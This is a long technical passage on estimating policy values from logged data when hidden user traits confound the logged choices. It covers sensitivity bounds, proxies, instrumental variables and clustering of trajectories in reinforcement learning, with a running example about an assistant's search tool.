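| 100 with easy questions | short, 70 succeed | short, 70 succeed |
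| 200 with moderate questions | long, 70 succeed | short, 110 succeed |
| 100 with hard questions | long, 20 succeed | long, 20 succeed |

The new policy raises the overall success rate from 40% to 50% and doesn't lower it for any of the three groups. But the rate falls from 70% to 60% among short conversations and from 30% to 20% among long ones, the same percentages as in Pearl's drug table. This happens because the moderate questions, which were the easier ones among long conversations, moved to the short conversations, where they are the harder ones. The company should use the pooled result because the policy changes the length of conversations.

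The same thing happens with school grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes data in which the average verbal score on the SAT, an American college admission test, rose from 501 to 516 between 1992 and 2002 but fell within every group of students who had the same grades. If schools give higher grades over time, the best students in each group move up to the next one, which can lower the average of both groups.

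#### Traits recorded before the action

Using only traits recorded before the action avoids this mistake, but it isn't always enough. Suppose enthusiasts for new features often request the tool, professionals often have hard questions, and both tend to buy a subscription. The log records subscriptions but not the other two traits. Subscription is then a collider, like staying to the end of the session in the previous section. If the two traits are otherwise unrelated and have no other influence, the pooled comparison is correct. But among subscribers, non-enthusiasts are more likely than enthusiasts to be professionals, so splitting by subscription makes the tool look better than it is.

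### Traits missing from the log

A split can meet the back-door criterion only if the log records the right trait. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) examined three hours of advertising data from the search engine Bing. The second advertisement on a page got more clicks when the system expected the top one to be popular, but the researchers found the opposite when they split the data. They cautioned that unknown confounders could reverse the conclusion again.

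If the assistant's log doesn't record difficulty, the company sees only the bottom row of the table, with scores of 0.51 and 0.78. It would see the same row if the assistant had chosen every action by coin flip and the tool really lowered the success rate by 27 points. No calculation on that row can distinguish the two cases, though an analyst can sometimes bound the error by assuming a limit on the hidden trait's influence.

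Adjusting for an imperfect measure of difficulty may not help much. Suppose the company uses a classifier that correctly labels 80% of easy questions and 80% of hard ones, with errors unrelated to anything else. Among questions labelled easy, the tool scores 0.68 and direct answers score 0.86. Among those labelled hard, the scores are 0.43 and 0.60. After adjustment, the tool still looks 18 points worse, although it is actually 7.5 points better. Direct answers score higher in both groups, so an analyst who used these labels to check for Simpson's paradox would find no reversal and might trust the pooled result even more.

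## When the hidden type influenced the logged choices

In the log with the search button, tool calls succeeded 72% of the time, but always using the tool would succeed only 60% of the time. The logged rate was 12 points too high because type P users requested the tool more often and it also worked better for them.

### The size of the bias

Let e(u) be the probability that a user of type u gets the tool, and m(u) the success rate of that type with the tool. Let p be the average of e(u), which is the share of all users who get the tool. Each type appears among the logged tool calls in proportion to e(u), so their average outcome is E[e(u)m(u)] / p. The true value of "always tool" is E[m(u)]. The difference is:

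bias = E[e(u)m(u)] / p − E[m(u)] = Cov(e(u), m(u)) / p

The covariance is the mean of the products minus the product of the means. In the two-type example, the mean of the products is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the product of the means is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The covariance is 0.06, and the bias is 0.06 / 0.5 = 0.12. For direct answers, the covariance is 0.03 and the bias is 0.06, so they score 0.66 instead of 0.60. If the log records context, the formula applies separately within each context.

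Survey statisticians face the same problem when some people don't respond. *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) cites Bethlehem's 1988 result that the bias depends on the covariance between people's answers and their probability of responding.

The bias is zero if every type is equally likely to get the action, or if the action works equally well for every type. In Jeunen and London's simulation, the item with general appeal meets the second condition, so its score of 0.7 was correct regardless of how the system chose which item to show. If the two groups were the same size, the niche item's true value would be 0.5. If the logging policy showed each group its less suitable item with probability ε, the formula would give the niche item a score of 1 − ε, and the niche item would wrongly rank first whenever ε was below 0.3.

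The formula also applies to policies that mix actions. Suppose the company considers replacing the button with a coin flip. This would lower the success rate from 0.69 to 0.60, but the estimated value is 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.69, which shows no change.

### Why the log cannot reveal the bias

Jeunen and London write the bias in terms of weights. An analyst who doesn't know the types gives every successful tool call a weight of 2, but the correct weights are 1.25 for type P and 5 for type Q. Per user in the log, there are 0.32 successful calls from type P and 0.04 from type Q, so the error is 0.32 × (2 − 1.25) + 0.04 × (2 − 5) = 0.12. Since the log doesn't contain the correct weights, they conclude that the bias is not identified.

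The usual diagnostics don't detect the hidden type's influence. One compares the propensities with how often each action occurs, but the two will always match if the analyst estimated the propensities from those frequencies. Another checks that every action has some chance of appearing, which is true here.

Very different situations can produce the same log. In each world below, 1,000 users, split evenly between the two types, generate 500 tool calls, of which 360 succeed.

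| World | Chance of getting the tool | Success with the tool | True value of "always tool" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 for both types | 0.72 for both types | 0.72 |
| B | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.90 and 0 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.65 and 1 | 0.825 |

World B is the two-type example. If direct answers succeed 66% of the time for both types in the other three worlds, the direct-answer records also match across all four. "Always tool" would do better than the current system's 0.69 in worlds A and D and worse in B and C.

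Sometimes the missing trait is in the company's own database. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that normally chooses recommendations with one user feature, adds a second for a day and then drops it to reduce engineering work. When the team retrains its one-feature model on that day's log, the model omits a feature that influenced both the recommendations and the clicks.

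In the simulation, the click rate fell the next day and recovered the day after, once the training data came from the simpler policy again. In a simulated A/B test where both versions trained on a shared log, the drop lasted for the whole test. Training each version on its own log removed the bias but left each with less data. Another remedy is to adjust for the second feature during training, even if the deployed policy won't use it. Neither remedy helps when nobody recorded the trait.

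### Bounds from a limit on hidden influence

An analyst who can't identify the value may still be able to bound it by assuming a limit on how strongly the type affected the choice. The marginal sensitivity model, introduced by the statistician Zhiqiang Tan in 2006, does this with one number, Γ (gamma), which is at least 1:

1/Γ ≤ [e(u) / (1 − e(u))] / [p / (1 − p)] ≤ Γ

The fractions are odds, so a probability of 0.8 becomes 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Γ is the largest factor by which knowing a user's type could change the odds of getting the tool. If Γ = 1, the type had no influence on the choice. In the two-type example, the odds are 1 overall, 4 for P users and 1/4 for Q users, so Γ = 4. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021) points out that the model requires no assumption about what the type is. The model also requires no assumption about how the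 type affects outcomes.

To compute the bounds, we start with the log, where half the users got the tool and 72% of those users succeeded. If the other half would have succeeded at an unknown rate s with the tool, the value of "always tool" is 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5s = 0.36 + 0.5s.

By Bayes' rule, a type's share among direct-answer users divided by its share among tool users also lies between 1/Γ and Γ. The same limits therefore apply to outcomes. Compared with tool users, direct-answer users can have a success rate with the tool no lower than 1/Γ times as high, and a failure rate no lower than 1/Γ times as high. Neither rate can be more than Γ times as high. With Γ = 4:

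- The success rate s is at least 0.72 / 4 = 0.18, so the value is at least 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45.
- The failure rate is at least 0.28 / 4 = 0.07, so s is at most 0.93 and the value at most 0.36 + 0.465 = 0.825.

These are the values in worlds C and D, so no tighter bounds are possible without further assumptions. Statisticians call such bounds sharp.

| Γ | Chance of getting the tool, by type | Lower bound | Upper bound |
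|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 1.21 | 45% to 55% | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 1.5 | 40% to 60% | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 20% to 80% | 0.45 | 0.825 |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 0.36 | 0.86 |

The second row matters most to the company. "Always tool" beats the current system only if the direct-answer users, who succeeded 66% of the time without the tool, would fail less than 34% of the time with it. Tool users failed 28% of the time, so the gain disappears if the direct-answer users' failure rate with the tool would be about 1.21 times as high (0.34 / 0.28). A hidden trait that moved the chance of pressing the button by only five points in either direction could therefore undo the apparent gain, if it was also closely enough related to failure.

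For logs with many contexts or more than two outcomes, *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) instead gives each logged outcome an unknown weight between p + (1 − p)/Γ and p + Γ(1 − p), here 0.625 and 2.5. The weights must average 1. Without this requirement, the upper bound in the example would be 0.72 × 2.5 = 1.8. A linear program, a standard optimisation method, finds the weights that give the lowest average outcome.

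Namkoong and colleagues found that a similar constraint made a large difference. They simulated sepsis treatment in which unrecorded traits influenced whether patients received antibiotics at the start, and compared a policy that always gave them then with one that didn't. Their constrained bounds showed that the antibiotic policy was better for any Γ up to 5.6, which was above the true value of 5, while bounds that simply multiplied the weights by Γ or 1/Γ became inconclusive at 1.75. The method assumed that hidden traits affected only one known decision, because the error can grow exponentially with the number of decisions they affect.

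Their Γ isn't directly comparable with the one in the table because it follows an older model by Paul Rosenbaum, which compares the odds of two types with each other instead of with the overall odds. In the two-type example, Rosenbaum's Γ would be 4 / (1/4) = 16. Tan (2022), in *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding*, shows that a marginal Γ implies a Rosenbaum Γ of at most its square. A Rosenbaum Γ of 5.6 could therefore correspond to a marginal Γ between about 2.4 and 5.6.

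Bounds can also guide the choice of policy. In *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) derive sharp bounds for policies with any number of discrete actions, then search for the policy with the best worst-case value. They also extend the method to improvements over an existing policy. Earlier methods had to solve a less stable optimisation problem. For the assistant with Γ = 4, the worst case is 0.45 for "always tool" and about 0.41 for "always direct". The current system's value is known to be 0.69, so a cautious company would keep the button.

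### Choosing a value for Γ

These bounds depend on Γ, an assumed limit on the hidden type's influence that nobody has measured. A company that wants to launch the tool could choose Γ = 1.1 and report a gain, while a sceptic could choose 4 and report that the data are inconclusive. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an estimate with a narrow range as trustworthy despite confounding, but the estimate is trustworthy only if Γ is set high enough.

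One response, which Namkoong and colleagues recommend, is to report the value of Γ at which the conclusion changes and let readers judge whether it is plausible. They also suggest asking the people who made the logged decisions, such as doctors, how much unrecorded information influenced them. For the assistant, the conclusion changes at Γ = 1.21, which is low. The button exists to let users act on what they know, so a stronger influence than that seems likely.

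Another response, called benchmarking, compares the hidden trait with recorded ones. Suppose half the users are on phones and press the button 60% of the time, while desktop users press it 40% of the time. Leaving the device out of the log would hide an influence of Γ = 1.5. If the company believes no hidden trait has more influence than the device, it can use 1.5 as its limit. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) describes two versions of this comparison. Researchers can pick recorded traits they expect to be about as influential as the hidden ones, or work out how many recorded traits would together be influential enough to overturn the result.

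Benchmarking makes Γ easier to interpret but doesn't measure it. In the example, a limit of 1.5 gives bounds of 0.65 and 0.77, which exclude the true value of 0.60. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) warns that benchmarks don't bound the real confounder unless researchers make the strong assumption that it resembles the recorded traits. *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) adds that benchmarking can't rule out omitted confounders and is most useful when researchers already know a lot about what drives the choices. The objection therefore still holds against presenting a benchmarked range as a guarantee. It is weaker against reporting the critical value, which doesn't require choosing Γ.

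### A small randomised sample

A randomised trial can provide evidence about Γ. Suppose the company gives the tool to 200 randomly chosen users and 60% of them succeed. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 67%, which excludes the log's 72%. If the true figure is 60%, the direct-answer users must fail 52% of the time with the tool, so Γ is at least 0.52 / 0.28 = 1.86.

This is a lower bound, well below the true value of 4. The trial by itself can therefore show that an assumed limit on the confounding is too low, but not that it is high enough for contexts the trial didn't cover.

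In *Hidden yet quantifiable*, De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023) turned this reasoning into a statistical test based on average treatment effects. They applied it to the Women's Health Initiative, which studied hormone replacement therapy in a randomised trial and an observational study. The observational study suggested that the therapy protected against heart disease and stroke, while the trial indicated the opposite. Later work traced much of the conflict to a hidden trait, how long ago each woman had started the therapy.

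For coronary heart disease, the test put Γ at 1.22 or more, above the critical value of 1.16 at which the study's conclusion became uncertain. This seemingly modest hidden influence was enough to make the observational conclusion unreliable. When the researchers excluded women who had used the therapy before, the minimum Γ fell to 1.009, below the new critical value of 1.017, though a test for any confounding at all would still have rejected the study. For stroke, the minimum stayed above the critical value even after the exclusion, which fits experts' suspicion that other hidden factors remain.

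The test assumes that people with the same recorded traits respond in the same way on average in the trial and in the log. If they don't, the difference may look like confounding. The test also misses biases that cancel out in the average and has little power when the hidden trait is only weakly related to outcomes.

A trial can also help correct the estimate. In a synthetic experiment, *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimation Under Hidden Confounders* (2025) improved its estimates with only a small number of randomised records, but simply adding those records to the observational data did not produce this improvement. Jin and Syrgkanis's method for language models, which combines a small experiment with replayed outputs, avoids choosing Γ but requires assumptions about how the models' outputs lead to ratings. Pairing a trial with a log of free choices can also narrow the bounds on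 how many individuals a policy harms.

### Instrumental variables

If the company can't override users' choices, it may still be able to influence them at random. Suppose it shows a randomly chosen half of users a message recommending web search. The message is an instrument, meaning something that changes the action but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. The Wald ratio divides the change in outcomes by the change in tool use:

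effect = (success with message − success without) / (tool use with message − tool use without)

If the message raises tool use from 80% to 90% among P users and from 20% to 50% among Q users, overall tool use rises from 50% to 70% and success falls from 69% to 66%. Dividing the change in success by the change in tool use gives −0.03 / 0.2 = −0.15, so the tool appears to lower success by 15 percentage points even though its average effect on all users is zero.

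The calculation correctly gives the average effect on users who called the tool only because of the message, three quarters of whom were type Q. Even this result requires the company to assume that the message affects success only through tool use and never leads anyone to use the tool less. Reading the ratio as the effect on all users requires a further assumption, such as that the effect doesn't vary with the hidden type, but here it does.

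*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested causal foundation models, which learn from many simulated datasets and then estimate effects in new data without retraining. The benchmark generated each dataset once and gave the models different information about it, such as an instrument or proxies for the hidden trait. No foundation model was consistently best, and a general predictive model combined with the standard formula for each setting was competitive with them and beat several. But in the simulated data, the hidden trait changed users' outcomes by the same amount with either action, so the benchmark didn't test cases where an action has opposite effects on different types.

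### Proxies for the hidden type

A log may also contain proxies for the hidden type. Treating a proxy as the type itself leaves some of the bias, as with the question classifier in the previous section. Proximal causal inference uses two kinds of proxy. *ProximalFM* (2026), which uses this framework to estimate CATEs, explains that both carry information about the hidden type, but one may be directly related to the action and the other to the outcome.

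Suppose some users have pinned the search button to their toolbar, which may make them press it more often. Some have also signed up for news alerts, which reflects an interest in current facts. The 500 users who got the tool look like this:

| Pinned the button | Users | Signed up for alerts | Success with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 400 | 70% | 76% |
| No | 100 | 45% | 56% |

The analyst looks for a score h₁ for users with alerts and h₀ for users without, such that the average score matches the success rate in both rows:

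0.70h₁ + 0.30h₀ = 0.76 and 0.45h₁ + 0.55h₀ = 0.56

The solution is h₁ = 1 and h₀ = 0.2. Half of all users have alerts, so this gives the correct value for "always tool": 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60. Statisticians call these scores a bridge function. Averaging them gives the correct value for each hidden type, and therefore for any mix of types, even though the scores themselves aren't the success rates of the two groups.

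*Proximal Causal Learning under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) sets out the assumptions. Among users with the same type and recorded traits, pinning the button must be unrelated to success once the action is known, and alerts must be unrelated to both pinning and the action. The hidden type and recorded traits must account for all the confounding. Finally, the proxies must vary enough with the type, a condition called "completeness". If alerts were equally common in both rows, the equations would have no unique solution. Proxies with only two values also can't distinguish three types whose success rates are unrestricted.

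Even valid proxies can give unstable results. In the example, a one-point error in one success rate changes the gap between h₁ and h₀ by 0.04. If the share with alerts differed by 5 points between the rows instead of 25, the same error would change the gap by 0.2. In *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding*, Jung (2026) identifies this instability as a weakness of existing methods, especially when there are many proxies. Jung's method instead learns a short summary of the traits and proxies that makes the groups receiving each action comparable, then adjusts for that summary. The analyst doesn't have to assign a role to each proxy.

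Other methods model the hidden type directly. *Policy Evaluation with Latent Confounders via Optimal Balance* (Bennett and Kallus, 2019) estimates a policy's value by reweighting the log, but proves that no single set of weights is unbiased for every possible relationship between type and outcome. In the two-type log, a weight of 1.67 on each tool call would give the correct success rate, but an outcome unrelated to type would need a weight of 2.

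They therefore choose weights that keep the error small across a class of plausible relationships, and prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the log grows. The proof assumes that the analyst knows how likely each type is given the proxies and the action. In practice the analyst has to estimate this too, and Jung notes that bias remains if the modelled type doesn't match the real one.

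## Hidden types that last through many decisions

A user's type can last for a whole conversation or for years of using the same assistant. How much this distorts an offline estimate depends on the method and on how much history the log contains for each user.

### Markov decision processes and fitted Q-evaluation

Researchers usually describe repeated decisions as a Markov decision process. At each step, the policy observes a state, such as whether the user is active, and chooses an action. The user's response produces a reward and a new state. The number of steps is the horizon, H, and the value of a policy is its average total reward. The process is "Markov" if the probabilities of the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action.

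A lasting hidden type breaks this assumption because earlier events contain information about it. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) points out that these models apply the same rule to two people with the same recorded state, even if stable, unmeasured differences lead them to respond differently in the long run.

Fitted Q-evaluation relies on the Markov assumption. It starts at the last step, where it averages the logged rewards for each combination of state and action. It then moves back one step at a time, adding the estimated value of the state that followed:

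Q_h(s, a) = average of [reward + Σ π(a′|s′) Q_{h+1}(s′, a′)] over the records with state s and action a at step h

Here s′ is the next state, π is the target policy and the sum runs over the possible next actions a′. If there are too many states to average separately, a fitted model predicts the values instead. The method can join pieces of different users' histories, so no single user needs to have followed the target policy from start to finish. Joining histories makes the method efficient, but it can also make the estimates wrong when users have lasting hidden types.

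### A two-step example

Suppose a company gives new users a free trial of two answers. A fair coin flip determines whether each answer uses the search tool (action 1) or not (action 0). Half the users are type 1, professionals who prefer answers based on a search and can afford a subscription. The other half are type 0, students who prefer direct answers and never subscribe.

After the first answer, users who got the kind they prefer become engaged, and the others go idle. The log records this state but not the type. At the end of the trial, every engaged type 1 user subscribes, which counts as a reward of 1. Nobody else subscribes, and the second answer makes no difference. With 400 users, the result is, on average:

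| First action | Type | Users | State afterwards | Subscriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | engaged | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | idle | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | idle | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | engaged | 0 |

Fitted Q-evaluation begins with the second step. Of the 200 engaged users, 100 subscribed, so the method assigns a value of 0.5 to the engaged state and 0 to the idle state. Each first action led to engagement half the time, so the estimate for both "always 1" and "always 0" is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

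In fact, "always 1" would engage every type 1 user, and half of all users would subscribe, for a true value of 0.5. "Always 0" would engage only users who never subscribe, so its true value is 0. A company that relied on the estimates might choose "always 0" and get no subscriptions.

### Why the mix of types depends on the policy

The error arises because the same state contains different users under different policies. Half the engaged users in the log are type 1, but all of them would be type 1 under "always 1" and none would be under "always 0". Fitted Q-evaluation applies the logged mix to both policies.

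If the logging policy had chosen action 1 with probability q, a share q of the engaged users would have been type 1. The method would have scored every target policy at 0.5q, which is the value of the logging policy. With q = 0.9, it would have scored "always 0" at 0.45.

The coin flip did not depend on the type, so confounding did not cause the error. An analyst who correctly set the sensitivity parameter Γ to 1 would get bounds that shrink to the same wrong number.

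An analyst could score both policies correctly from this log by including the first action in the state. Of the 200 users whose first answer used the tool, 100 subscribed, and none of the other users did. The analyst would then value "engaged after action 1" at 1 and "engaged after action 0" at 0. More generally, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the complete history before each action is enough to identify a policy's value, given overlap, consistency and no hidden influence on the logged actions beyond that history. However, the number of possible histories grows quickly. With two actions and two states at each step after a common start, there are 262,144 possible histories before the tenth action, so most logs would contain few users with any given history.

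### Weighting whole trajectories

A trajectory is one user's full sequence of states, actions and rewards. Inverse propensity scoring can weight it as a whole:

w = [π(a₁|h₁) / π₀(a₁|h₁)] × [π(a₂|h₂) / π₀(a₂|h₂)] × … × [π(a_H|h_H) / π₀(a_H|h_H)]

Here h is the recorded history before each action. The type affects users' responses in the same way under both policies, so it cancels out of the ratio. In the example, 100 of the 400 users got the tool twice, and 50 of them subscribed. Each has a weight of 4, so the estimate for "always 1" is 4 × 50 / 400 = 0.5. The estimate for "always 0" is 0.

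The disadvantage is that the variance grows exponentially with the number of answers, H. Suppose each trial ends in a single outcome of 0 or 1, and "always 1" has a true value of 0.5 however long the trial is. If a fair coin chooses each answer, the variance of a single weighted outcome is 0.5 × 2^H − 0.25. For a standard error of 0.05, the company would need 700 users for two answers, about 205,000 for ten and about 210 million for twenty.

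Some methods avoid this growth by weighting each state instead of the whole trajectory. The weight is the ratio of how often the state occurs under the target policy to how often it occurs under the logging policy. A lasting hidden type misleads these methods too. In the example, half the users are engaged in the log and under either target policy, so the ratio is 1 and both target policies again score 0.25.

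*What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) notes that statistically efficient methods are available if the system is Markov and the log contains every state through which long-term effects operate. The paper belongs to a line of research that instead reduces variance by studying only small changes to the policy already in use. For example, if the company considered raising the probability of a tool call from 0.50 to 0.55, no ten-step trajectory would have a weight above 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. But the results wouldn't reliably show the effect of always calling the tool.

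### Fresh and lasting hidden traits

How badly a step-by-step estimate fails depends on how long the hidden trait lasts. Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Latent Confounders*, consider a phone app that advises people with diabetes when to inject insulin. The log omits meals and exercise, which affect both blood glucose and the timing of injections. If these events occur independently of the past at each step, earlier actions don't change how common they are in a given state. Fitted Q-evaluation is then correct as long as the logging policy ignored meals and exercise.

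Kausik and colleagues show that if the logging policy responded to fresh traits, the error of fitted Q-evaluation is at most of order εH², where Γ = 1 + ε. They also construct two worlds that produce identical logs but in which the same policy's value differs by 2εH.

Bennett and colleagues get a single estimate by assuming that the analyst has a correct model of how the hidden trait relates to the states and actions. Their method also works with traits that are nearly fresh, but the error bound includes the difference between how often a state occurs overall and how often it occurs for each type. That difference is large in the two-step example. Under "always 1", engaged type 1 users are twice as common as in the log and there are no engaged type 0 users, while the total number of engaged users is the same.

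Kausik and colleagues use a simple process to prove that fitted Q-evaluation can fail when traits carry over between steps. A user is either active or inactive, and the reward is 1 whenever an active user gets action 1. Each user also has a hidden streak that lasts until the policy first chooses action 0. During the streak, action 1 always keeps the user active. Once the streak ends, it never returns, and the user is active at each later step with probability only 1/H.

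After ten coin flips, about one user in 1,024 still has the streak. Almost every user active later in the log has lost it and will probably be inactive at the next step. Fitted Q-evaluation assumes that the same would happen under "always 1", although that policy would preserve every streak. Over 1,000 steps, "always 1" earns 1,000, but the estimate is about 11.

The error can also grow with the horizon when the type is fixed, unlike the streak, which an action can end. Suppose that users in the two-step example stay engaged or idle after the trial, and that engaged type 1 users make 12 monthly payments instead of one. "Always 1" would then average 6 payments per user and "always 0" would average none, but fitted Q-evaluation would estimate 3 for both.

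### Clustering trajectories before evaluating them

Kausik and colleagues propose an algorithm that groups trajectories by type. The analyst must choose the number of clusters, and the algorithm weights the policy's estimated value in each cluster by that cluster's share of the trajectories.

If the clusters match the types, everyone in a cluster has the same type, so fitted Q-evaluation works within each cluster and the type can't confound its estimates. In the two-step example, "always 1" is worth 1 in the type 1 cluster and 0 in the other, which gives the correct average of 0.5.

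The guarantee requires several conditions:

- **Mixing:** each type's trajectories must settle into a stable pattern of states and actions that doesn't depend on where they started.
- **Separation:** for every pair of types, there must be some state and action that both types reach often enough and after which they behave differently enough.
- **Coverage:** the log must include the states and actions that the target policy would produce.
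- **Length:** each trajectory must be longer than the time needed for mixing, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of trajectories.

Under these conditions, the number of trajectories needed to estimate the total reward within a given error grows roughly with the square of the horizon. This is much slower than with whole-trajectory weighting, which can require twice as many trajectories for each added step.

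The length condition matters because short histories put users in the wrong clusters. Suppose the company has records of earlier tool calls, which succeeded 80% of the time for type 1 users and 40% for type 0 users. Even if it knew these rates and assigned each user to the more likely type, the results would depend heavily on the number of calls:

| Earlier tool calls per user | Users in the wrong cluster | Estimate for "always 1" | Estimate for "always 0" |
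|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no clustering) | – | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 1% | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| True value | – | 0.50 | 0 |

Adding more users can't always make up for short histories. Kausik and colleagues describe a process that resembles a course with n skills, in which each action can add or remove at most one skill and the types differ only once users have most of the skills. If everyone starts with no skills and the log follows them for at most n/4 steps, it contains no evidence of the types. Two worlds can then produce the same log even though a policy's value for users who start with every skill differs greatly between them. This is also a failure of coverage, because the log never includes the states where the types differ.

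The researchers tested the algorithm in a simulator of sepsis treatment. They hid whether each patient had diabetes, although the simulated doctors took it into account. They also hid glucose readings during clustering, because those would have made the types easy to identify. Over 30 trials with 60 steps per patient, their clustering method generally led to more accurate policy values than a standard alternative that started from random guesses about the groups. It also did much better than fitted Q-evaluation without clusters.

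The experiment shows that clustering can recover most of what an analyst would have learned from the missing diagnosis, but the test had only two sharply defined types and fairly long histories. The researchers also had to estimate the benchmark values, by running fitted Q-evaluation separately on patients with and without diabetes. It remains unclear from this test how well the method would work on hospital records, where nobody knows the number of types or whether distinct types exist.

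#### Types that form a continuum

Users may differ by degree instead of belonging to separate types. Suppose each user in the two-step example has a number θ, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Action 1 engages the user with probability θ and action 0 with probability 1 − θ, and an engaged user subscribes with probability θ. The true values are:

- always 1: E[θ × θ] = 1/3
- always 0: E[(1 − θ) × θ] = 1/6

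Fitted Q-evaluation multiplies the averages instead of averaging the products, so it scores both policies at 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Each score is off by 1/12, the variance of θ. In the original example, where θ was always 0 or 1, the variance and the error were both 0.25.

Splitting these users into two clusters at θ = 0.5 would reduce the variance within each cluster to 1/48. The estimates would be 0.31 and 0.19, close to the true values of 0.33 and 0.17. A rough split can therefore be good enough to estimate the population average, even if the clusters aren't real types.

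Clustering is less useful for judging individuals. In the lower cluster, the true value of "always 1" ranges from 0 to 0.25, but every individual gets the same estimate, 0.06. Using more clusters would help, but neighbouring clusters would then differ less, so telling them apart would require longer histories. The guarantee of exact clustering doesn't apply, because there is no gap between one type and the next.

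### Other models of lasting differences

The clustering algorithm above must be given the number of types. Chen, Song and Jordan (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Data*, estimate that number from the data. Their "auto-clustered" method gives each person a separate Q-function, the function estimated by fitted Q-evaluation, but penalizes differences between people, which pulls similar people's functions together into groups. The method can combine evidence across people and time, so a small group can still have an accurate estimate if its members' histories are long.

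The method assumes a fixed number of groups, with gaps between them larger than the estimation error. If people vary continuously, some will always be too similar to separate, and the number of groups the method finds may depend on the amount of data and the strength of the penalty. Short histories in a small log also make groups hard to separate, because they increase the estimation error.

Chen and colleagues found evidence of hidden groups in sepsis records from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients. When they fitted a single linear Q-function to the records, the prediction errors had two peaks, at about −4 and 4. The errors had one peak near zero with the auto-clustered method.

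The improvement suggests the single model missed something, but two peaks don't prove there are two lasting types. If each patient's outcome is a fair coin flip between 0 and 1, the correct prediction is 0.5 for everyone, and the errors still have two peaks, at −0.5 and 0.5.

#### Separate factors for people and time

Bian, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Off-policy Evaluation in Doubly Inhomogeneous Environments*, allow every person to be different, so they don't need distinct groups. They also allow conditions to change over time. In their basic model, the reward is a sum:

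reward = person's factor + time period's factor + effect of state and action + noise

The person's factor might reflect education, and the time factor might reflect a holiday that affects everyone. The additive model handles a continuum of users but assumes that an action has the same effect on all of them. In the example with types P and Q, if coin flips determined the actions over a long history, the model would predict success rates with the tool of 65% for P users and 55% for Q users, instead of the true 80% and 40%. The average of 60% is correct, but both individual predictions are off by 15 points.

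Bian and colleagues also describe versions in which a person's factor can depend on the action or interact with the time period. These versions are more realistic for hidden types that respond in opposite ways, but they are harder to use because each person's history must provide evidence about each action separately.

An evaluator might want any of four quantities: the average over all people and times, one person's average over time, everyone's average at one time, or one person's expected reward at one time. Adding either people or time periods reduces the error in the overall average, but the error in one person's average shrinks only as that person's history gets longer. For example, if a user succeeds half the time, 25 answers give a standard error of 0.1 for that user's success rate, however many other users are in the log.

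#### The two-way deconfounder

*Two-way Deconfounder for Off-policy Evaluation in Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to logs in which the hidden factors also influenced the actions. A neural network learns one set of numbers for each person and another for each time period while predicting both the logged actions and what followed them. The analyst then simulates the target policy with the fitted model. Unlike the additive model, the network allows the factors and actions to interact.

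The method assumes that every hidden confounder is either fixed for a person or shared by everyone at a given time. For an assistant, this would cover a user's profession or a service outage, but not one user's deadline on a particular day. With 1,000 users and 50 steps, the model has to estimate 1,050 sets of hidden factors, compared with 50,000 if each record had its own. Even so, the estimate of each user's factors depends on that user's history, so it is uncertain when the history is short. The error bound also grows in proportion to the number of steps, because simulation errors accumulate.

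Yu and colleagues tested what happens when some confounders are specific to both a person and a time, which violates the method's assumption. In a simple simulation, the method stayed fairly accurate until the assumption failed completely. In a simulation of tumour growth, it outperformed the other methods only when the assumption held exactly. These results make it hard to know how much protection the method gives in a real log.

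The hospital data provide little further support. On records of about 3,700 sepsis patients, with up to 20 steps each, the deconfounder's average prediction error was 0.251, compared with 0.252 for a model without hidden factors. This difference is negligible given standard errors of about 0.006 and 0.005. Both models also ranked a policy tailored to individual patients above three simpler ones, as the researchers had expected, but nobody knows the true values of those policies.

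#### Learning a policy for each person

In *Reinforcement Learning for Individual Optimal Policy from Heterogeneous Data*, Miao, Shahbaba and Qu (2025) learn a separate policy for each person instead of only evaluating one policy for everyone. They argue that learning separately within each cluster wastes information the clusters share. In their model, everyone shares one Q-function and one general form of policy, but each person has a hidden variable that adjusts both. A penalty pulls the hidden variables of people in the same subgroup closer together. To avoid relying on overestimates, the method scores policies by their lowest estimated value among the Q-functions that fit the data well enough, then chooses those with the highest score.

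This sharing makes overlap easier. A user who has only received direct answers provides no evidence about the tool, but others in the same subgroup may provide some. Miao and colleagues therefore require the log to cover the relevant states and actions for each subgroup, not for each person. They intend the method to work even with few people if the histories are long, as is common with health apps.

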